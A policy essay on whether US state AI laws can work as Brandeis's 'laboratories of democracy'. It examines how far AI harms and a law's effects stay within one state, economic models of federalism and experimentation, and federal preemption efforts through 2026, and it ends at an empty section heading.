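# Which AI risks are contained enough for state policy experiments to work

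## State laws as experiments and the AI question

Each US state writes its own law on much of daily life, so one state can try a rule and the others can learn from the result. This is why people call the states "laboratories of democracy." *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper on state AI policy, calls this their "canonical role." The label matters more than usual for artificial intelligence because the states have passed hundreds of laws on it and Congress almost none. Whether the label fits depends on the risk. A rule on how health insurers in one state use software is a very different experiment from a rule on a chatbot that the whole country uses.

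The idea of state laws as experiments goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Brandeis wrote that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country." People tend to remember the laboratory and forget the phrase about risk. Brandeis wrote that phrase as a plain description of federalism, but his argument depends on it. If a policy does put other states at risk, they become part of the experiment without having agreed to it.

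The case concerned a 1925 Oklahoma law that treated ice-making as a public utility. Nobody could open a plant without a license from the state's Corporation Commission, which could refuse one where existing plants already met the local need. The New State Ice Company, which had a license and $500,000 invested in Oklahoma City, sued Liebmann, who had bought land there and started building a plant without a license. Liebmann won because six justices held that Oklahoma had violated the Fourteenth Amendment by shutting people out of an ordinary trade. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the six, accepted that states may experiment, but not that calling a law an experiment exempts it from the Constitution.

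The best-known sentence about state experiments comes from Brandeis's dissent in a case that stopped one. Later courts moved closer to his view. The Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings that recognize broad legislative authority have effectively superseded it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's article *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*.

Brandeis defended state experiments without claiming that the ice law was wise. Writing in the Depression, he said that nobody knew whether the boldest plans for controlling excess capacity were sound. His case for experiment rested on that ignorance: the social sciences were "largely uncharted seas," and inventors had made progress by trial and error. Nobody knows much about which AI rules work either. But software is harder to contain within a state than ice was. Oklahoma's ice plants sold to a small area around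 them because freight was expensive relative to the value of the load and the load shrank on the way, and neither constraint applies to software.

A spillover is a cost or benefit of one state's choice that falls on people outside it. Containment is the degree to which a harm, or a law's effect, stays inside the state where it arises. Even Oklahoma City's ice trade was not fully contained, since about 3 percent of sales in April 1930 went to icing railway cars. Reversibility is whether people can repair a harm, or at least stop it from growing, once they see it.

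### What states regulate, and what can override them

A state can legislate without permission from Congress. Lawyers call its general authority over health, safety, morals and welfare the police power, and Brandeis traced the ice law to it. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, though courts read some of them very broadly, especially the power over interstate commerce. States use the police power to license doctors, supervise insurers, punish deceptive sales practices and run most of the courts in which injured people sue.

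States first regulated AI indirectly, through privacy laws. Kohler counted at least nineteen states that had adopted broad consumer privacy laws since 2018. Most of these laws include rules on automated decisions or profiling, which apply to AI systems whether or not legislators had AI in mind. States then began to regulate AI directly. Utah required chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a user asks, Florida and California required disclosures on certain political ads made with AI, and Colorado put duties on companies whose systems help decide who gets a job or a loan. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports at least six new laws restricting how health insurers use AI, in Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic ones such as Washington.

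Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so conflicting state rules give way. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, or a court can infer preemption when a state law obstructs a federal scheme. The extent of preemption greatly affects how much states can experiment. If Congress sets a ceiling, no state may go further than the national rule. If it sets a floor, states can try stricter rules but not weaker ones. Even without an act of Congress, a court can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

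### Copying and learning

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others. A legislator may copy a neighboring state's law because it worked, but also because a lobbyist supplied the draft, because voters had read about it, or because copying a law is quicker than writing one. Policy learning is narrower and covers only decisions, whether to adopt or reject a policy, that are based on evidence of how it performed elsewhere.

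Oklahoma's ice law spread. Arkansas passed a similar act in 1929, and legislators introduced bills in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas. Brandeis listed all of these in a footnote, but he gave no indication there that anyone in those states had looked at what happened to ice service in Oklahoma. This diffusion may or may not have involved learning from Oklahoma's results.

AI laws spread in much the same way. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, warns in *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that legislators "often borrow or mimic" other states' ideas and bills. In the first half of 2026, Brennen counted fourteen state laws on companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing personal conversation. Most of these laws build on two that California and New York enacted in 2025, which left very little time to find out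 how the original two had affected users. The laboratory argument depends on states learning from the results of earlier laws. Without that learning, a bad law can spread across the country as fast as a good one.

### The position at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), told clients to plan for fifty different regulatory frameworks and not to expect preemption soon. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones.

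How many state AI laws there are depends on who is counting:

| Source | Period | State laws enacted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, NYU Center on Technology Policy | 2025 | 159, in 46 states | AI laws, with 37 data center laws counted separately |
| Brennen, NYU Center on Technology Policy | January 1 to July 1, 2026 | 109, in 29 states | AI laws, with 28 data center laws counted separately |
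| MultiState.ai | 2025 | 144, from 1,208 bills | AI-related laws |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | 27, in 14 states | laws that affect private developers and deployers |

MultiState.ai, which tracks state legislation, published its figure in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, along with its 2024 figure of 99 laws from 634 bills. The count in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* is far smaller, even though it covers three years. The smaller count may be more useful here, because a law that creates a study group or sets rules for how state agencies buy software can be sensible and still teach other states nothing about regulating companies. Considerably fewer laws could serve as experiments on private AI firms than the headline totals suggest.

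The 2026 total will end up higher than 109. The startup advocacy group Engine, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), put the year's AI bills at more than 1,500, in 45 states, and California's governor signed more AI laws on September 30 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Industry groups dislike the variety. They complain that definitions, obligations and enforcement differ from state to state, which raises compliance costs (Jones, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026). Those costs are real, but it is hard to see how anyone could compare rules if every state had the same one.

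The federal executive branch has tried to reduce the variety among state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he complained that fifty regimes make compliance hard, especially for startups, that some state laws push "ideological bias" into models, and that some "regulate beyond State borders." The third complaint amounts to saying that those laws fail Brandeis's forgotten condition that a state's experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country.

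A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Trump did not try to. He used lawsuits, money and agencies:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when its own statute already preempts them.
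- White House advisers must draft a preempting statute for Congress. It may not touch child safety, most rules on data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

Almost a year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has argued throughout that the administration has no power to preempt state law by itself.

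The order may have slowed the states down a little. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an agency story from June, reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI in spite of the president. By Brennen's count, they were slightly behind the previous year's pace, with 109 laws by July 1 compared with 121, and the number of states enacting them had dropped from 39 to 29. He thinks federal pressure may explain some of that drop. The broadband money is a poor explanation, though. States that had enacted AI laws by July had less of it at stake on average ($742 million, compared with $921 million for the others), but he calculated that the gap would reverse once California enacted one, which it since has. Legislators also moved toward child safety and data centers, two of the subjects Trump had exempted, but Brennen expects both would have drawn plenty of bills anyway.

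Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, and the sponsors of the leading House bill are already rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

### Four tests

A state law works as an experiment, in the sense that Brandeis had in mind, to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. Harm contained: if things go wrong, the people who suffer are mostly in the state that made the choice.
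2. Harm reversible: people can repair the damage, or stop it from growing, once they see it.
3. Law's effect contained: the law changes what people and firms do in that state and leaves conduct elsewhere roughly as it was.
4. Effect measurable in time: someone can work out what the law did while other governments can still use the answer.

The two tests on harm show whether the damage from a failed trial would be tolerable, and the two on the law's effect show whether anyone would learn from the trial. A law can easily do well on one pair and badly on the other.

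Oklahoma's ice law passes all four tests. If the new system led to bad ice service, the affected towns were in Oklahoma. If the Commission kept out a plant that a town needed, it could license one the next year. Ice plants in Kansas operated as before. Complaints could also be counted, and customers reportedly filed 375 formal ones against ice companies in 1924, the year before the law. But complaints might have fallen without the Commission's help, because households were buying refrigerators. American factories made about 75,000 household refrigerators in 1925, and stores sold an estimated 965,000 in 1931. A comparison with towns across the Kansas line, which had the same summers and refrigerators but no ice law, would have helped separate the two causes.

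Suppose one state lets shops sell antibiotics without a prescription. This law fails all four tests. Shoppers drive in from neighboring states, so the law changes conduct well outside the state's borders. Heavier use breeds resistant bacteria, which travelers carry everywhere. Repealing the law does not make a failed drug work again. Resistance also takes years to build up, and by the time researchers could see it in the data, it would have reached the states they wanted to compare against.

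AI risks range from ones like the ice plant to ones like the pharmacy, and some pass one test but badly fail another.

### Other reasons to act

A law's value as an experiment does not settle whether a state should pass it. The ice law was a nearly ideal experiment, but six justices struck it down because they thought it took away a basic liberty and fostered monopoly, not because of spillovers. A law can also fail as an experiment and still be worth having. If a neighboring state allows antibiotics to be sold without a prescription, a state's own prescription rule will not keep resistant bacteria out or teach anyone much, but it will still slow the spread of resistance somewhat and protect some of the state's residents.

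Governor Gavin Newsom of California made an argument of this kind in 2024. While vetoing a bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, he defended the state's right to act on those risks and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. He argued that someone has to deal with the risk and that Congress might not, rather than proposing a trial for other states to watch. Kohler describes another motive, the "California Effect," in which a rule from a very large state becomes a standard well beyond it. A legislator who seeks this wants the law to have effects outside the state. If it does, the law has achieved her aim but is a poor experiment by the third test.

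The modest case for state experiments is that if a law goes badly, only the people of the state that tried it bear the consequences. Supporters lose that argument once a California rule changes a product that Texans use, because Texans then bear some of the burden without having had a vote on the rule. Texans may also get some of the protection. Supporters then have to defend the law on its merits, as they would a national one, and show that preventing the harm justifies the burden on everyone the law affects.

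## Why several state trials can teach more than one national rule

Economists make two arguments for letting states write their own rules. The first is that people in different states want different things, and fifty laws can match their wishes better than one. The second is that nobody knows the best rule yet, and many attempts are more likely to turn up a good one. These arguments are in tension, because larger differences between states strengthen the case for separate laws but make one state's results less useful to another.

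### The argument from fit

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates set out the argument for fitting policy to local preferences, known as the decentralization theorem. It concerns public goods, which everyone in an area shares, such as clean water or protection from a dangerous product. Suppose people in different states want different amounts of a public good, no state's choice affects its neighbors, and a central government could not supply the good more cheaply. Then letting each state choose its own level is at least as good as any single national level, and usually better. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) later extended the reasoning to taxes.

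Each state could pick the same level Congress would, at the same cost. If a state picks a different level, it is because its residents prefer it, and the choice affects nobody else, so some people gain and nobody loses.

Suppose three states want employers to audit their hiring software one, three and five times a decade, respectively, and each state's loss is the square of the gap between the number it wants and the number it gets. The best single national rule requires three audits, which leaves the first and third states with a loss of 4 each. Separate rules cut the total loss from 8 to 0. If all three states wanted about three audits, separate laws would hardly be worth passing. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, noted that the size of the gain also depends on how sharply demand responds to price and how much costs vary across places.

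American states do seem to want different things. *Strength in Diversity?* (Garcia-Milà, McGuire and Oates, 2017) found more variation in spending per person between US states than between the regions of any other country it compared. In 2011 the state government's share of school spending ran from 29 percent in South Dakota to 89 percent in Hawaii. Some of the variation in spending must come from income rather than taste, but states also differ on divorce, inheritance and capital punishment, where income explains less. On AI, lawmakers in some states see a duty to test hiring software for bias as basic fairness, while President Trump complained in his order of state laws that push ideology into AI models.

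The condition about spillovers matters most, and Oates sorted pollutants by it. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so no state controls its own climate, and the standard has to be national or wider. The effects of drinking water quality are almost purely local. Most pollution falls in between, doing some damage in the state that emits it and some in neighboring states. Oates thought central intervention could help in these mixed cases, but he stressed that a uniform national standard would generally not be the best outcome. Among AI laws, a rule on how one state's insurers use claims software looks more like the drinking water case, while a rule on a model that anyone in the country can download looks more like the carbon dioxide case.

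The theorem also assumes that state governments pursue their residents' interests. They might instead compete for business by offering lax rules, in a "race to the bottom." In some models Oates reviewed, competition leads states to efficient standards, provided they are small, ignore their rivals' moves and have the right taxes available. In others, states can tax only mobile capital, so they lose revenue whenever a company leaves, and they set standards too low. A state that hopes to host AI companies has the same reason to regulate them lightly.

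### The argument from discovery

Oates's theorem assumes that each state already knows what it will get from each level of a public good. The argument for parallel trials starts from the fact that nobody knows this about AI rules.

Suppose that every possible rule on hiring software has a true quality, and that quality across all possible rules follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Congress picks blind, it gets a rule of quality 0 on average. Now let *n* states each pick blind, wait for results, and then all adopt the best of the *n* rules. The expected quality of that rule is

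E[best of *n*] = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of possible rules that are worse than *x*.

| Number of independent trials | Expected quality of the best rule | Share of possible rules worse than that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 99% |

Trials in five states produce slightly more than half the gain that trials in all fifty would, so the country does not need every legislature to act. People are also no worse off on average during the trial period, because the typical state's rule is as good as the one Congress would have picked. But some states end up with bad rules, and their residents live with them until the legislature changes them.

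These figures assume that the states design their rules independently. If they all work from the same draft, so that the qualities of their rules have a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves. The best rule from fifty such states would be slightly worse (1.12) than the best from five independent ones (1.16). The companion-chatbot laws of early 2026 mostly build on the same two originals, so they probably amount to far fewer independent trials than there are laws.

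The benefit of several trials also depends on how accurately their results can be measured. If the error in measuring each rule is as large as the real differences between rules, the gain from five trials falls from 1.16 to 0.82. It will look like 1.64, because measurement error has usually inflated the top state's result. Legislators who copy that state's rule should then expect about half the improvement it reported.

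Finally, the other states must be free to copy the best rule, and it must work for them. A federal limit on how strict state rules can be could forbid the rule that worked best. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, observed that a policy may suit some regions less well than others because they differ in voters' tastes, demographics, mix of businesses and economic health. California's experience supervising AI developers may be of little use to a state that has no developers. A rule on health insurers should be easier to copy, since every state has insurers and a regulator that already supervises them.

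Congress could run such trials itself by assigning different rules to different places. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) points out that central governments often do this. A 2003 survey in Britain counted well over 100 local pilot schemes in five years, and officials chose the sites to provide proper controls. A central government can also make sure its trials cover a wide range of policies. To learn how speed limits affect accidents, for example, it can test limits across the whole range, whereas states choosing for themselves may all pick from the same few.

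Strumpf assumed instead that a central government has to apply one policy everywhere, partly because representatives of places assigned the least attractive trial would try to block it. His assumption seems closer to the truth for AI in the United States. Congress has not passed one comprehensive AI statute, let alone several to test side by side, so the realistic alternative to state trials is one national rule or none.

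### Who pays for the first trial

Suppose a trial costs the state that runs it 5, and the lesson is worth 1 to each of the fifty states. The country gains 50 − 5 = 45, but the state that runs the trial gets 1 − 5 = −4. Each state therefore waits for another to run the trial, which economists call free-riding, and the country forgoes the gain.

Payments from the other states would fix this. If each of the other 49 paid 0.1 to the state running the trial, all 50 would end up 0.9 ahead. But states have no routine way to charge others for the lessons of a trial, and anyone can read a statute for free.

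For an AI law, the cost of 5 covers drafting, enforcement staff, lawyers to defend the law in court and perhaps the loss of a company that moves away. The December 2025 executive order raised that cost by threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, but it didn't make the lesson more valuable to the state that pays for it.

Yet states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025, so they do not seem to be waiting. Legislators probably want to protect their own residents, or to get credit for passing a law, and would act whether or not anyone else learned from it. If the law in the example is worth 6 at home, the state passes it. But states still have little reason to pay for the parts that mainly benefit outsiders, such as collecting data before the law takes effect, hiring an evaluator and publishing a disappointing result. Because of this free-riding, the country may learn little from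 the many laws states pass.

In Strumpf's model, two regions choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain one, and each can watch the other. The more closely their results correlate, the more tempting it is for each to wait for the other to go first. Having more untested policies to choose from can help, because a region learns more by trying something its neighbor isn't trying. But in Cai and Treisman's model, if one policy is clearly more likely to succeed than the rest, or if lessons transfer poorly between districts, every district may try the same policy and leave untested others that are less likely to succeed but still worth trying. AI legislation looks closer to this second case, since legislators so often start from the same few bills.

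### What elections do to experiments

A failed trial can end a governor's or legislator's career, while copying another state's success is safe. Rose-Ackerman (1980) was the first to model this problem, arguing in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that politicians who want to keep their jobs have too little incentive to experiment when they can benefit from trials elsewhere.

Cai and Treisman then compared local elections with national ones, in a model whose journal version is Cai and Treisman (2009). There are three districts and two periods. A district can keep its current policy or try a new one. In one of their examples, the current policy is worth 0, and the new one is worth 1 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails. If the new policy succeeds, the district repeats it in the second period and the others can copy it. For simplicity, suppose that copies work as well as the original and that voters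 care equally about both periods.

For example, a district that tries a policy with a 40 percent chance of success would lose 0.8 on average in the first period (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2). It would gain 0.4 on average in the second, because it would continue the policy only if it worked. The district would end up 0.4 behind, so its politicians don't run the trial. But each of the other two districts would have gained 0.4 on average by copying the policy if it succeeded, leaving the three together 0.4 ahead.

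Suppose candidates for national office compete by offering a plan for all three districts. A candidate needs only two of them to win, so she can promise to run the trial in the third. This also works for trials that leave the country worse off overall. With a 30 percent chance of success, the test district loses 0.8 over the two periods and the others gain 0.3 each, so the plan beats doing nothing by two districts to one even though the country loses 0.2.

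Cai and Treisman conclude that local governments experiment too little and central governments usually too much. The gap widens as the number of districts grows, because local governments are more tempted to wait for others' results, while a central government moves toward using about half the country as a test site. On this view, Congress might willingly experiment with AI rules, but it would test them on people who had voted against being the test site.

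They also point out that, of the thirty countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, the United States was 23rd to pass national legislation on old-age pensions, disability or survivors' benefits. Counting the first state laws instead moves it up only to about 18th. This is weak evidence against the laboratory argument because the rankings show when countries adopted programs, not how much they had experimented beforehand. The United States also differs from the countries ahead of it in many ways besides federalism.

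The model can be extended to trials that also harm other districts, as when a state loosens its pollution controls to attract investment. The harm, however large, does not change the local decision, because the people who suffer it vote elsewhere. States may then run more trials than a central government would, and the extra ones make the country worse off. A state that shielded the developers of powerful AI models from lawsuits to attract them might be running a trial like this.

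Other electoral models are more favorable to state experimentation. In *Policy Innovation in Federal Systems* (Kotsogiannis and Schwager, 2004), governors run for president after a term at home, and able governors experiment to show voters their ability. A federal system can then innovate more than a unitary one. The paper selects one equilibrium to show that this is possible, which is far from showing that it is usual. In *Laboratories of Democracy*, a later model of politicians' career concerns published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, local politicians try more varied policies than national ones under certain conditions, but the country learns more only if the districts are sufficiently alike.

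An ambitious governor could well be moved to sign the first AI law of its kind, but her ambition gives her much less reason to find out whether the law worked, since the results may come after the election.

### Harmonizing after the trials

A state can also run a trial that is of little use to anyone else. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, built a model in which states choose both whether to experiment and what to experiment with. Their 2013 working paper gives the full derivation. There are two states and three stages:

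1. Each state picks a policy, which is a point on a line. Each has a favorite point, and it loses more the further its final policy lies from that point.
2. Each state decides whether to pay for a trial of its policy. If the trial succeeds, the policy becomes more valuable by 1 to any state that uses it.
3. Both states see the results. Each keeps its own policy or switches to the other's.

When two states each try a policy, one state's trial is useful to the other only if one succeeds and the other fails. Because that might happen, the states do best together if each tries a policy slightly closer to what the other prefers, which makes it less painful to switch to the other's policy later.

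Left to themselves, two moderately similar states both run trials, but of policies that neither likes much. If State A is about to test a policy that State B would happily copy, B can skip its own trial and wait. A wants B to run a trial too, in case A's fails, so A moves its policy away from B's favorite, just far enough that B no longer wants to rely on copying it. B does the same to A. If the states are very different, neither is tempted to wait, and each tests its own favorite. If they are nearly identical, a state would have to move its policy too far from its own favorite to deter copying, so one runs a trial while the other watches.

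Callander and Harstad then add a national government that waits for the results before imposing one of the two policies on both states. If only one trial succeeded, it picks that policy. Otherwise it picks the one closer to the median voter. This is wasteful after the fact, since a state may have to give up a policy that was working well. But expecting it makes states more willing to run trials, because a state that sits out may have to adopt its neighbor's failed policy, while a state that succeeds where its neighbor fails gets to keep its own. Neither state then has to move its policy as far from the other's to discourage free-riding.

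In their numerical example a trial costs 1/4 and succeeds a third of the time, and a state's loss is the square of the distance from its favorite. If the two favorites are 0.3 apart, the equations give these results:

| Arrangement | Distance between the two policies | Expected payoff per state |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint plan | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each state decides for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| National government harmonizes after the trials | 0.56 | 0.21 |

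Harmonizing recovers only about a quarter of what the states lose by acting separately. In this example, harmonizing does more harm than good once the states' favorite policies are more than 0.35 apart.

If Congress preempted state AI laws now, it would be harmonizing policy before it had results to choose between. If it let states go first and said it would later build a national rule on whatever had worked, states would have a reason to compete. It could do this, for instance, by passing a preemption law that takes effect only after some years. Callander's example of this process, in an article by Andrews (2015), is the Affordable Care Act, which adopted elements of the health reform Massachusetts had enacted under Governor Mitt Romney. But no state had agreed in advance to adopt the winner, and in the model, states change their behavior because they expect policy to be harmonized.

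The result is also fragile, because harmonizing helps only if trials fail more often than they succeed. The condition becomes much stricter with more states, since the chance of success must be below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states, or 2 percent for fifty states. With so many trials, somebody else will almost certainly succeed, so a state that succeeds will probably have to adopt another state's policy anyway. Taken literally, the model implies that fifty states should be left alone unless nearly every AI law is going to fail.

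Callander and Harstad also found that payments between states can work better than harmonizing. If a state that copies a policy has to pay the state that developed it, the right payment produces the best joint plan without a national rule. Federal grants to states that run useful trials would be a rough equivalent.

Some extensions of the model weaken the case for separate state trials. If states gain enough just from having the same policy, harmonizing is the better choice. When the AI industry complains about compliance costs, it is claiming that this gain is large, which is more plausible for a chatbot sold in every state than for an insurer that already deals with a separate regulator in each one. Making results easier to copy can also discourage trials. The best-of-*n* calculation depends on results that everyone can see and use, but in this model, states are more willing to wait for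 others' results when those results are easier to copy.

The model leaves out any harm that a trial does to neighboring states, and it doesn't let states opt out of the national policy. California's legislators also seem unlikely to design AI bills to be unappealing to Texas, as the model would suggest. But they do write them for California's voters and companies, and the result may be just as hard for Texas to use. States whose leaders object to the aim of a bias-audit law might not adopt it even if it worked as intended. Other states' aims are closer. Iowa and Washington have both restricted how health insurers use AI, and if either finds out whether its rule reduces wrongful denials of care, the other should be able to use the answer.

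## Whether a harm stays in one state and can be undone

If Iowa's rule on insurance software fails, most of the people harmed will be Iowans whose insurers wrongly refused their claims, and the legislature can change the rule the following year. Other AI harms are harder to assign to one state. They can involve up to four parties, who may all be in different states: the developer that builds a model, the deployer that puts it into a product or uses it to make decisions, the user who operates it, and the victim.

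Whether a harm stays in one state depends on where the victims are, but whom a state can order to stop depends on where the developer, deployer and user are. Some states will have many victims and none of the companies responsible, while California could easily have many of those companies and few victims.

| Party | A denied insurance claim | A released set of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A software firm, often in another state | A firm or laboratory anywhere in the world |
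| Deployer | An insurer that the state licenses | Anyone who downloads the file |
| User | The insurer's claims staff | Anyone the deployer lets in |
| Victim | A policyholder in the state | Anyone, anywhere |

Sanders (2026) points out in *States are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI* that states are the primary regulators of insurance. A state can therefore order an insurer to reopen a claim even if the software that handled it was made elsewhere. Paying the claim late repairs much of the damage, unless the policyholder's health got worse while she waited.

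A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. A state can fine a developer based there for publishing the weights, but the fine does not remove copies from other people's computers. Nobody can recall weights after release, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than thirty countries and international bodies advised on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks spread across borders and that people can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily.

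A state could instead require its developers to keep their weights private and offer their models only through their own servers. A developer could then correct a model, or switch it off, for all users at once. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a state that restricts its own developers may delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only some months.

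### How harm crosses state lines

Harmful content spreads because it is easy to copy. A man in Ohio can use an app from a Florida company to make a fake nude image of a woman in Oregon, and the image can be on websites in several countries by evening. An Ohio court can punish him, but anyone who saved the image can post it again.

When many deployers share one model, a flaw in it can harm people in many states at once, without the harm spreading from one state to another. If employers in forty states rent the same screening tool, and it marks down applicants who took time off to raise children, applicants in all forty states are disadvantaged at the same time. The vendor can also fix the tool everywhere in a single day if it still controls the model.

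Harm from an AI system can spread through computer networks and disease to people who never used it. An attacker who breaks into one hospital's computers can often reach other hospitals that run the same software, and air travel spreads an infection whether it began naturally or someone started it with a model's help.

Markets can spread a loss quickly. Trading programs react to one another's sales, so one large order can set off many more. US regulators traced part of the stock market crash of May 6, 2010 to a single automated sell order. The shares that fell belonged to savers throughout the country, so the harm was national. It was still largely reversible, because most prices recovered within the hour and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

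### What a state leaves out of its calculation

A state that lets harm spread beyond its borders bears only part of that harm. California has roughly 12 percent of the US population and 0.5 percent of the world's, so Californians would bear about 12 percent of the harm from a disaster that affected everyone in the country equally, and about 0.5 percent if it affected everyone in the world equally.

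Suppose that looser rules for AI developers would bring California 1 in jobs and taxes, but create some chance of a disaster that costs 100. If the legislature considers only Californians, it will accept the looser rules whenever the gain exceeds California's share of the expected loss:

1 > *s* × *p* × 100

where *s* is California's share of the loss and *p* is the chance of the disaster.

| Where the loss falls | California's share of a loss of 100 | Chance of disaster below which looser rules pay for Californians |
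|---|---|---|
| Only on Californians | 100 | 1% |
| Evenly across the United States | 12 | About 8% |
| Evenly across the world | 0.5 | Any chance, even certainty |

The arithmetic in the last row is right, though the row is an absurd description of how legislators think. Even if a global loss of 100 were guaranteed, Californians would lose only half as much as they gained. A guaranteed national loss would also look acceptable for Wyoming, which has about 0.2 percent of the US population.

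The calculation assumes that the gain stays in the state. Revesz (1996), in *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities*, describes this for pollution, where the state with the factory gets the jobs and tax revenue and the state downwind gets much of the smoke. AI developers' payrolls are concentrated in a few places, but people everywhere use their products. If the benefits spread as widely as the harm, California would undercount both by the same factor and might still reach the right decision. A state with no developers could make the opposite mistake and regulate too strictly, because most of the burden would fall on companies and customers elsewhere.

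Legislators sometimes protect people outside their state. California's legislature passed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk even though most of the people it might have protected lived elsewhere. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The arithmetic describes an incentive, which other motives can outweigh. But an argument that relies on those motives is different from Brandeis's, in which the state that takes the risk also bears it.

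### Which government should handle a spillover

In environmental law, the matching principle assigns each problem to the smallest government whose territory contains it. Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey argued for it in *Externalities and the Matching Principle* (1996). A city would handle a noisy workshop, a state would handle a lake inside its borders, and Congress would handle smoke that drifts from Ohio to New York. All the harm from a government's mistakes would then fall on its own residents.

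Revesz accepts spillovers as a sound reason for federal rules but rejects the other common reason, the race to the bottom. He had argued earlier that competition for industry need not leave states worse off, and that if Congress stopped them from competing on pollution rules, they would compete on something else. He also shows that the two problems can occur separately. A state could keep its own air very clean by having factories build tall smokestacks near the border, which would send the pollution to its neighbors. Similarly, a state could bar its own hospitals from using an untested AI model while inviting the developer to sell it from there to everyone else.

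Giving a problem to Congress does not guarantee a solution. The Clean Air Act set national limits on the concentration of pollution in local air. A state could meet them partly through taller stacks, which carried its pollution further away. Congress restricted the use of tall stacks in 1977 and added provisions to protect downwind states, but Revesz found in 1996 that those states had never succeeded in restraining upwind polluters. He thought the federal scheme might have made the problem worse. Esty, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, concluded that how governments regulate generally matters much more than which level of government regulates.

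The matching principle is also awkward to apply to AI because the same model can cause harms of very different reach. It might write a faulty denial letter in Des Moines and help someone attack a foreign bank, so the principle has to be applied to each kind of harm rather than to AI as a whole. The widest harms also extend beyond any one government's borders. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a Congress that considered only Americans would count about 4 percent of a loss spread evenly across the world's population. That is still eight times what California would count, which is a good reason to prefer a federal rule if Congress is willing to write one.

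### The case for living with spillovers

The matching principle treats spillovers as something to remove. Yale law scholars Gerken and Dawson argue in *Living Under Someone Else's Law* that this gives too much weight to self-rule and too little to the need for people who disagree to govern together. Spillovers are routine in a country with one market. Texas's choice of textbooks affects what other states' schools can buy, and guns from Virginia and Georgia turn up in New York. Removing such spillovers would mean giving up much of the national economy, and perhaps free movement between states.

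They also see benefits in the friction. If no state acts on an issue, a minority in Congress can get everything it wants by blocking a bill. Once one state's law affects the whole country, blocking no longer preserves the status quo, so the minority has a reason to bargain. People who have to live under another state's rule may also find that they mind it less than they expected.

Their main example is a 2010 California law that banned the sale of eggs from hens in cramped cages, wherever the hens lived. Farmers in other states had to buy new cages or give up the California market. By 2012 Congress was considering a bill that would have applied California's standard nationally, and large agricultural firms had started negotiating with animal welfare groups. The bill did not pass, and the California law took effect in 2015.

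AI has followed this pattern so far. Car makers once asked the federal government to override California's emissions rules, and AI companies now want a federal standard to replace the states' rules. State laws have put AI regulation on the national agenda, but, as with the eggs, Congress hasn't settled it. Gerken and Dawson seem right that spillovers start national arguments, though their own example gives little reason to expect those arguments to end in legislation.

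They add that spillovers create "much bigger laboratories," with more data in less time. More people do experience the policy, but a law that affects everyone leaves no unaffected group to compare them with.

Gerken and Dawson's argument works best when the people affected can see what is happening to them, object, and get it changed. An egg farmer in Missouri can do all three. The victims of a misused model may not know that a model was involved, and if someone has already released its weights, Congress can't recall them. Gerken and Dawson concede that people suffer when a state with lax pollution rules can let its pollution drift into states downwind. The most serious AI harms are more like that pollution than like the egg farmer's situation.

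### Three ways a loss can be irreversible

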